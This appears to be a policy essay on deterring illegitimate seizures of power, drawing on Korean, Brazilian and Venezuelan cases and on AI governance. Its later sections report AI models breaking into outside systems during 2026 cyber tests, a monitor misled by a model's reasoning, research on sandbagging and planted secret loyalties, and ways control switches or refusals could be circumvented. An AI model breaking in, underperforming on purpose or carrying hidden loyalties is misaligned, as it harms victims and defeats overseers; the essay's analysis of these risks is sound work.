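| Yoon Suk Yeol | Drones | 23 years, cut from 30 | Appeal ruling, December 2026 |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Drones | 23 years, cut from 30 | Appeal ruling, December 2026 |
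| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | Drones | 10 years, cut from 15 | Appeal ruling, December 2026 |
| Yeo In-hyung | Insurrection | 18 years | First ruling, September 2026 |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence | Insurrection | 15 years | First ruling, September 2026 |
| Moon Sang-ho, defence intelligence | Insurrection | 12 years | First ruling, September 2026 |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | Insurrection | 10 years | First ruling, September 2026 |
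| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces | Insurrection | 9 years | First ruling, September 2026 |

These are heavy sentences for helping with something that lasted a few hours. Even Kwak, who received the shortest of the five, got nine years because he had sent troops to the Assembly, even if he refused to have them drag anyone out. A future commander could reasonably conclude that refusing the first order is safest. One who has already obeyed it still has some reason to stop there, since Yeo, whom the court found guilty of trying to arrest politicians, received twice Kwak's sentence.

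Helpers can fear prosecution only if they realise they are doing something unlawful, and the drone case shows how this weakens deterrence. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the court called the plan to provoke North Korea highly reprehensible, but fear of punishment did not stop the drone flights about two months before martial law. An order to send a drone across a hostile border can look like ordinary military work to those carrying it out, while an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament can't.

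### Brazil's service commanders

Brazil's military leaders faced a similar choice after President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Bolsonaro discussed with the heads of the armed forces a draft decree that would have kept him in power. The navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, offered his support, but the army and air force commanders refused. The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, later testified that he had warned Bolsonaro of the legal consequences.

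In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one. It also convicted seven others, including Garnier. Bolsonaro received 27 years and three months and began serving the sentence that November. Garnier received 24 years. Prosecutors did not charge the two commanders who refused, and both testified.

This gives a future service chief a clearer incentive than the Korean sentences do. The three commanders heard much the same proposal, and the one who agreed went to prison even though nobody carried out the decree.

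### Other reasons to hesitate

Neither country's case proves that fear of punishment stopped the seizure. The Korean soldiers faced a crowd of unarmed citizens and live television cameras, and many seem to have had little idea what they were supposed to do. Some may simply have believed in democracy. The Brazilian commanders knew that the United States expected Brazil to respect the election result, so a coup would have begun with a serious diplomatic problem.

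Fear of punishment is also hard to separate from doubt about success. A court can punish a helper only if the seizure fails, so the officers with most reason to fear prison are the ones who expect it to fail. Singh's officers would have stayed out of a doomed coup even if the law had promised them an amnesty, because the surviving government could still have had them shot.

The officers' statements about their motives are useful but far from neutral. A general facing trial benefits from saying that he recognised an unlawful order and ignored it. Kwak's account is more credible because he gave it within three days, before anyone had charged him, but he could already see that the attempt had failed and that investigators would come.

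The evidence is also biased because trials like these follow failed seizures. When a coup succeeds, no prosecutor asks the captains whether they considered the risk of prison before they obeyed, so the record includes far more helpers who hesitated than helpers who considered the law and went ahead anyway.

The Korean guards are the best evidence that legal risk matters, because they changed their behaviour soon after a specific warning. A better test would compare units that had received such a warning with similar units in the same crisis that hadn't. Until someone finds such a comparison, it seems fair to say that fear of prosecution was one of several reasons for hesitation, and that even a minor reason can matter a lot in a coordination game.

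### When the helpers are machines

An AI system that can do a helper's job removes this source of hesitation, because it can't lose a pension or spend nine years in prison, and no later government can put it on trial. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that government AI agents may be much more willing than human staff to follow unlawful orders, unless their developers design them to obey the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that immunity rules often protect officials and the state from later liability. Fear of liability is therefore already weaker in government than in most workplaces, and some of what restrains people there must be conscience, professional pride or dislike of violence. An AI henchman would lack these motives as well as the fear of liability.

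Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could free a leader from needing human supporters. They add that, after a coup, the leader could also replace anyone who had helped, including close allies. A general who helps to install such a ruler may therefore lose the job he hoped to keep. This gives people a new reason to refuse, but only while the plotters still need people.

The effect on deterrence depends on how many humans remain. Suppose a seizure fails if any one of its helpers refuses, and that the threat of prosecution doubles each helper's chance of refusing from 5% to 10%:

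| Human helpers needed | Chance that all cooperate without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Under the same law and sentences, the threat of punishment cuts the chance of full cooperation by two-thirds when a seizure needs 20 helpers, but by only about 15% when it needs three. Replacing 17 of the 20 helpers with AI therefore removes most of the deterrent, even if three people still have to agree.

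Fewer helpers also means fewer witnesses. Kwak testified against Yoon, and Bolsonaro's former aide Mauro Cid gave evidence in Brazil under a plea agreement. Prosecutors can offer a frightened colonel a shorter sentence in return for testimony, but they have nothing to offer an AI system. If the leader can't delete the system's logs, they might be better evidence than anyone's memory.

Both effects change the leader's own calculation. In the running example, a plotter with a 50% chance of success has an expected gain of 50 and an expected penalty of 80. If AI helpers raise the chance of success to 60%, the expected gain rises to 60 and the expected penalty falls to 64, so the threat still just deters. If the loss of witnesses instead cuts the chance of punishment after failure from 80% to 60%, the expected gain stays at 50 and the expected penalty falls to 60, so the threat still deters. If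 both happen, the expected gain is 60 and the expected penalty is 48, so the plotter goes ahead.

### AI systems that refuse

Developers can, however, build AI systems that refuse to help seize power. The law could require this, and some companies already tell their models to refuse certain abuses of power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes much the same argument as Davidson and colleagues. Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

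The constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases Claude has to judge whether the power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the plan depends on concealment. Yoon's order to keep lawmakers from voting would fairly clearly fail these tests. The secret drone flights would be harder for a model to judge if it knew only the flight plan.

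The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ruled out using them for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. Someone seizing power would probably want to do at least one of these. But a request to draft an emergency decree or schedule troop movements might involve none of them on its face.

Such documents describe what a developer wants, and tests have found that models don't always behave accordingly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to instructions to cheat on small tasks, such as reporting dice rolls for money. When the instructions called for outright cheating, most of the people refused, whereas the models mostly complied. Adding warnings reduced the models' compliance,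 but the most effective warning was a specific ban on cheating in the user's own instructions, which a plotter would leave out.

These experiments used models that are about two years old, and a model that helps someone cheat at dice might still refuse to help overthrow a government. But the experiments compared people and machines directly, and the people were the better check, even with only a few dollars at stake and no prospect of prison.

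Success in one kind of test may also be weak evidence of success in another. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give models the goals and limits their developers want, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that refuses every test question about a coup might therefore still help if the request is split into a long series of routine administrative tasks. Nobody can run a realistic test of the situation that matters most, in which a head of government gives orders to AI systems that run much of the state.

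Even reliable refusal works differently in AI models than in people. Copies of a model are likely to all make the same decision, whereas officers can each decide separately. A leader can also reword a refused request and try again. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting past a model's training, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. An officer who received ten versions of the same unlawful order would know about the plot and could warn others.

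OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to act on their own initiative as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing, and Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. There are sensible reasons for these limits, since a model can misread a situation or fall for a forged document, and a false accusation could do serious harm. But they mean an AI system's refusal replaces only part of what Kwak did. He withheld his soldiers and then told the public, which made the attempt less likely to succeed and its leader more likely to go to prison.

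Refusal alone could still be enough. In the running example, if refusals lower the chance of success from 60% back to 50%, the expected penalty (60) again exceeds the expected gain (50), even though the witnesses are still missing. This works only if the leader can't replace the model with a more obedient one. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and a government that has its own model, or the weights of someone else's, could train it not to refuse.

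## Do unlawful steps come to light while courts can still act?

A government that trains its own AI model to obey every order may not break any law by doing so. Prosecutors can charge plotters with an attempt, victims can sue over a near miss, and regulators can penalise anyone who breaks a precondition rule. But they can do this only if a step is unlawful, someone outside the plot notices it, and there is enough time to act before the courts lose their independence.

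If each of these conditions held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold at once only 34% of the time. That is barely enough to deter the near-certain plotter in the earlier example, who gives up once the chance of discovery exceeds about a third.

### Takeovers by lawful steps

Officers who agree to arrest the president have already committed a crime, but an elected leader who takes control gradually may not commit a comparable one for years. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that classic coups and self-coups had become rarer since the Cold War, and that elected leaders more often weakened the checks on their power one at a time, through legislatures, courts and referendums.

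Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar who studies Hungary, calls one result of this a "Frankenstate". A government can copy each of its new rules from a respectable democracy, and together the rules can still make that government very hard to remove. A lawyer who challenges one of those rules has to explain what is wrong with something that works well elsewhere.

We can say roughly when Venezuela's highest court stopped being independent, though there is no obvious date on which the country stopped being a democracy. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in a free election in December 1998.

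| Year | Political events | The highest court |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Voters elect an assembly to write a new constitution; the assembly declares a judicial emergency and starts to purge judges | The Supreme Court accepts the emergency, its president resigns in protest, and a new tribunal replaces it |
| 2000 | Chávez wins a new six-year term | The new tribunal has 20 judges |
| 2002 | A coup removes Chávez for two days | The tribunal refuses to try four officers accused of taking part |
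| 2004 | The legislature adds 12 seats to the tribunal and appoints 17 judges | The tribunal loses its independence |
| 2005 | Chávez's opponents boycott the legislative election | The tribunal reverses its 2002 ruling |
| 2009 | Voters abolish term limits | Police arrest a lower-court judge hours after she releases a banker whom the government wanted in jail |
| 2015 | The opposition wins the legislature | The outgoing legislature appoints 13 more judges |
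| 2016 | President Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, governs without the legislature | The tribunal declares the legislature's acts void |
| 2017 | The attorney general, a long-time ally of the government, condemns a break in the constitutional order and loses her post | The tribunal briefly takes over the legislature's powers |

In 2002 the tribunal could still rule against the president on a matter he cared about intensely, but it apparently lost that ability after the legislature packed it in December 2004. *El TSJ al servicio de la revolución* (2014), by Canova and other Venezuelan lawyers, reviewed more than 45,000 of its later rulings and found none against the government. The judges themselves committed the most blatant breach of the constitution in 2017, more than twelve years after the packing.

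The 2004 law was arguably unlawful too. It let a simple majority of legislators annul a judge's appointment, although the constitution required two-thirds of them to remove a judge. But any challenge had to go to the tribunal that the law was about to enlarge, and the new appointments came only seven months after it passed.

Courts sometimes stop a leader in time. In Colombia, supporters of President Álvaro Uribe passed a law in 2009 calling a referendum on whether he could run for a third term. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in February 2010, partly because the campaign for the referendum had broken spending limits, and Uribe left office that August. The court was still independent, and it could rule on a single step with a clear date. The spending breach was fairly minor, but it helped the court block a possible third term, which is how precondition rules are meant to work.

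Davidson and colleagues expect that exclusive access to advanced AI will help leaders find legal weak points in constitutional safeguards. If so, future leaders may need to break the law less often than Chávez and Maduro did. Lawmakers can respond by outlawing more of the preparations for seizing power, for example by requiring the legislature's consent before software replaces officials.

### Finding a hidden objective

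Chávez's allies packed the court in public, whereas someone who plants a secret loyalty in an AI model does it privately. Inspectors therefore have to find evidence in the model or its training records.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could do something similar. They trained a model to exploit faults in the automated scoring that developers use to train models. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring favoured this. Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden objective then had three days to investigate the model.

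Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that the three teams with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only question the model and failed to find it.

Later researchers have found faster ways to use that kind of access. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's predictions before and after a stage of training and picks out the words that the training made more likely. On the model from the 2025 experiment, the method picked out "chocolate" and many other words linked to the hidden objective. But it requires the earlier version of the model, which an inspector may have to get from the company under investigation.

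Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour spread across them. One kind was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool. On the models that were hardest to audit, it averaged 22% across all the tools. If these were the chances of catching a real plotter, 35.5% would barely be enough to deter the plotter in the earlier example, and 22% would not be enough. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so newer models would presumably do better. However, a prosecutor couldn't use ten guesses as evidence in court, although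 a correct guess would tell investigators where to look for it.

Tools for looking inside the models helped less than tools for asking more varied questions. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which only the team without inside access failed. The reason may be that the AI investigator never saw the training data, while the three successful teams did.

Questioning worked even less well in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Auditors who didn't know whom a model favoured got no revealing answers with any of five fixed techniques, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When they knew the beneficiary, up to 5 of 30 answers (17%) revealed the loyalty.

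Seventeen per cent is the share of answers, not audits, that revealed the loyalty, and one such answer might be enough to start an investigation. A seizure of power also has few plausible beneficiaries, so an inspector could ask every model about the company's chief executive, the head of government and a handful of generals. This would still be unreliable. When the loyalty made up a much smaller part of the model's training, at most 1 answer in 30 revealed it. An automated auditor that knew the beneficiary's name also couldn't reliably tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones.

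The better results from checking the training data are based on only a few samples. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 samples that the checker found most suspicious were poisoned. When only about 3% was poisoned, 1 of the 3 most suspicious was. The paper warns that more sophisticated attackers might get past such checks. Even one flagged sample could justify a closer look, but a court couldn't tell from it who had put it there.

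Inspectors can also make false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its auditors had up to 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities during tests, while the models' builders tried to mislead them. They identified one of the two that were, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three that were not. With up to 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

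A regulator with that record would soon lose its cases and its credibility. But the same experiment suggests a way around the problem for capability thresholds. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that had been underperforming. A regulator could use such training to measure what a model can do, without having to prove that anyone had hidden it.

Researchers planted all of these hidden behaviours, mostly in small or older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance of catching a real chief executive. The advantage of seeing the training records is more likely to apply in a real case.

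### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody was plotting to seize power. The models were trying to complete their test exercises, and the companies that built them disclosed most of the incidents. But the incidents show how long it can take for an AI company, the public and a regulator to learn about a serious breach.

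| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 9 September |

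Hugging Face itself detected the attack. It told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw an AI agent reach the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. The staff shut the server down and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

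So people inside a company can see a problem weeks before it becomes serious without anyone stopping it. OpenAI's staff had no motive to ignore the alarm, but a chief executive leading a plot would have one, and might also be the person who decides whether to stop.

Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two victims it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The review also missed some runs, including the one from January. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

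In an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It also tested whether new monitors would have caught the three main incidents. One kind would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the real internet as a simulation.

An outside inspector would have needed the company's records to carry out these searches. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, is now investigating with wide access to those records, but its access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, rather than on audit rights.

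The one clear exception to disclosure by the developer came on 4 August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Government testers can therefore discover some misconduct without a company's help, at least when they run the model themselves.

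A plotter wouldn't search the company's records for evidence of a crime and then publish it. Delays in a real plot could therefore be much longer than those in the table. But few people were looking for break-ins like these before July. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably catch such break-ins.

### How quickly officials responded

The European Commission asked both companies for information in October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of the EU's power to enforce its AI rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. That would be about five or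 six months after the attack, and any fine would come later.

Part of this delay arose because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after all the break-ins in the table. A later case might therefore move faster.

It is also unclear whether the companies broke the EU's AI Act. The act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing, but Stanciuc reports that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. So a regulator may struggle to identify an unlawful step by a company even when the company admits that its model broke into someone else's computers.

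AI development moved faster than this. By 9 September, a month before the Commission asked its first questions, Anthropic was comparing Claude Mythos 5 with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A company could gain a decisive lead over its rivals, and perhaps use it, between a breach and the start of a formal investigation.

To prevent a seizure, though, officials only need to stop the dangerous conduct in time, and the courts can then take years to decide the penalty. The quickest responses in 2026 came from people and systems close to the problem. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, the library's security systems removed it within about an hour, although 15 computers had already run it.

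A regulator with the power to suspend access immediately could act almost as quickly, but it would first have to find out about the breach. In 2026, that took Anthropic about seven months in the slowest case.

### Which seizures leave time for a case

Courts have the best chance of acting in time against a conventional coup plot, which is a crime from the start and has accomplices who might talk. If the plotters act before anyone stops them but fail, they leave plenty of evidence. South Korean investigators, for example, arrested President Yoon six weeks after he declared martial law.

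Tampering with a model can also be strong grounds for a case if the law forbids the tampering itself, because nobody then has to prove a plot. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their models had done weeks or months earlier because they had kept detailed records. A regulator could do the same if the plotter couldn't delete such records. The case would come in time if the plotter still needed months to prepare, but not if the altered model could help seize power within days.

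A gradual takeover by an elected leader may involve nothing that can be prosecuted until the courts are no longer independent. Judges might still block an important step before then, as they did in Colombia. Such a ruling can stop a takeover, but Uribe lost only the chance of a third term. The prospect of being blocked therefore does little to deter leaders from trying, and it gives them some reason to replace the judges first.

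Undetected secret loyalties are the hardest case. Planting one might be a serious crime, but until the model acted on it, there might be no victim to complain and none of the warning shots that Weil's near-miss damages depend on. Prosecutors would have a much better chance if an inspector found poisoned training data before the army or a ministry bought the system, and if records showed who put it there.

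## Do controls on preconditions hold against the people they bind?

According to the regress objection, anyone strong enough to seize a state can also cancel inspections. For example, a minister could cancel an inspection meant to find poisoned training data. AI controls are too new to show whether the objection is right. But rulers have spent decades trying to keep any one commander from controlling all of a country's soldiers, and political scientists have measured how well that works.

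### Rival armed forces

Many rulers keep presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command, a strategy known as counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined statistics on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. De Bruin's wider dataset covers 110 countries between 1960 and 2010.

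There are two likely explanations. Plotters might find it hard to coordinate several separate forces, or members of a rival force might have reasons to fight back. De Bruin found that resistance mattered more than coordination problems. A guard regiment that expects to lose its pay and rank under a new ruler has good reason to resist, and even brief resistance can convince other officers that the coup will fail.

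But counterbalancing can provoke coups. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), De Bruin argues that it breeds resentment in the regular army and that the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Ghana's 1966 coup showed both effects. Army officers resented President Kwame Nkrumah's well-equipped guard regiment, and when they moved against him, the regiment fought for hours before it surrendered. Rival forces also make it more likely that a coup attempt will become a civil war, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021).

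The running example helps explain the provoked attempts. A plotter with a 50% chance of success has an expected gain of 50 and an expected penalty of 80, so acting is worth −30 and he does nothing. Suppose a new guard will then take over his budget and influence, which costs him 40 if he does nothing. Acting is now the better choice, at −30 against −40, although the law and his chance of success have not changed.

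A rival force can make coups less likely to succeed but more likely to be attempted, and the two effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly chance of a successful coup is 2%. If a rival force cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 6%, the yearly chance of a successful coup is still 1.8%.

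*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) draws on recent research finding that rulers' success in protecting themselves from coups depends heavily on when they do it. For AI, this suggests dividing control of military systems before anyone has sole control of them. A commander who already had sole control might use it before a new overseer was ready.

The evidence only partly applies to AI systems. Guards resist a coup because they have something to lose, but an AI system has no pay or rank to lose. The people who command the systems would need both a reason to resist and the ability to give orders that the plotter can't override. If two rival ministries used the same model, a single secret loyalty in that model could compromise both.

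Another limit is that counterbalancing protects rulers. A presidential guard answers to the president and might well help with a self-coup, as Yoon's guards helped him resist arrest in January 2025. De Bruin's findings are therefore more reassuring about generals than about heads of government. To restrain a president, a rival force would have to answer to someone else, and few countries have tried that.

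### Nuclear weapons custody

The United States controls its nuclear weapons mainly by limiting access to them. It also has laws against misusing them, but it would be unwise to rely on the threat of prison to stop an officer from starting a nuclear war.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each of the two people must be able to recognise an improper act by the other. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Many weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only with a code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry.

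As far as the public knows, nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, but the controls have failed in smaller ways. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the Minuteman unlock codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

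Two officers must agree to turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, including the briefcase he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. The defence minister, one of the plotters, had another briefcase. The heads of the air force, the navy and the missile forces reportedly agreed not to obey a launch order from the plotters. So the plotters had gained part of the formal controls, and the remaining protection came from several commanders who could each refuse.

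A two-person rule would suit rare actions on an AI system, such as copying its weights or removing its safeguards. It would not suit ordinary use, because a second person cannot approve each of a million requests. Theft of a model is also harder to notice than the loss of a warhead, because copying leaves the original in place. A missing warhead leaves an empty rack, although in one case nobody looked for 36 hours.

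### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Davidson and colleagues argued that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested this in 2026.

The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see how the department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

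In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

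Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing any business with it. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Within a week, the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and several other agencies had started phasing out Claude.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, although nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

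Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law to cover the risk that any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

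On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

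So far, the terms have restrained the company more than the government. Anthropic never agreed to remove them, but the department could stop being its customer. Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If each of five suppliers independently had a 60% chance of refusing an improper demand, the chance that all five would refuse is only 8%. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but it also gives a government more chances to find one that will comply.

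Nobody outside the department could check whether it kept to the terms, and even asking about a use proved risky. The department said it distrusted Anthropic partly because an executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive had already told the department that the company had no objection.

The department's position is partly reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who supports the designation, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system they depend on. Most people would also want an elected government, not a company, to decide how to fight a war. But these are reasons to put the limits in a statute. If Congress had banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for all lawful uses would have automatically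 excluded such surveillance.

The appeals court's reading of the law also creates a problem for law-following AI. If a supplier trains a model to refuse certain orders, a customer that wants them carried out and thinks they are lawful could treat the refusal as a supply chain risk. The supplier would be much safer if a statute required it to build in the refusal.

### Who decides on restricted access

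Companies can limit what customers do with a model through contracts, and they can also choose their customers. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides which of them get it.

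The government is one of the applicants. After Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April, it gave access to some government partners, and Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. That was within weeks of the president's ban on all Anthropic products. Exclusive access to a model the government wanted may have given the company some protection that its contract did not. But the same advantage would help a company whose chief executive was plotting to seize power.

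The same problem arose in December with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Anthropic and OpenAI had found cryptographic weaknesses with the help of AI and told the government about them. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

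Publishing everything at once could have helped criminals and hostile states as well as defenders. But under this arrangement, only the two companies and whichever officials they told know what the weaknesses are. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, a claim outsiders can't easily check without seeing the weaknesses themselves. Neither the companies' restriction nor the NSA's reported request would guarantee the shared oversight of repairs that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

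### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to track the models running across its research infrastructure. The system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the models in training, and can raise an alarm or pause a job. To pause a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research but not its public services, which have separate controls.

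If Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It defends well against an insider who wants to disable the controls quietly, because disabling them also stops the insider's own work.

A stop order is a weaker defence against someone with the authority to lift it. 凤凰网's account doesn't mention anyone outside OpenAI who can issue a stop order or prevent a restart. A chief executive could presumably tell staff to approve a job, change what the monitors look for, or move a copy of the model to computers that don't check for permission. The staff might refuse, but the protection would then depend on them rather than on the technical controls.

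The 35 seconds also start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. A faster switch would have made no difference in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

One improvement would be to let any of several people stop a job but require all of them to approve a restart. Suppose there are three such people, including a regulator and a member of the board, and each has an independent 30% chance of acting on a real danger. The chance that at least one stops the job is 66%, compared with 3% if all three had to agree. But any of them could also halt legitimate work. For example, if the legislature's auditors ran their analysis on OpenAI's systems, a plotter with a stop button could halt it.

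### When leaders remove their overseers

All of these controls need people who can enforce them, and leaders have often tried to remove such people. Some famous cases had very different results:

| Overseer | What the leader or government did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US special prosecutor, 1973 | President Nixon had Archibald Cox dismissed while Cox was investigating him | A successor took over within two weeks, with stronger protection |
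| Hungary's data protection commissioner, 2012 | A new law ended his six-year term early | The EU's top court ruled against Hungary in 2014, but he didn't get the post back |
| Poland's Supreme Court, 2018 | A new law forced 27 of its 72 judges into early retirement | The EU's top court intervened within months, and the judges returned |
| US inspectors general, 2025 | President Trump dismissed about 17 without the legal notice | A judge ruled this unlawful eight months later but didn't reinstate them |
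| US council of inspectors general, 2025 | The White House withheld its funding | It released part of the money after senators objected |

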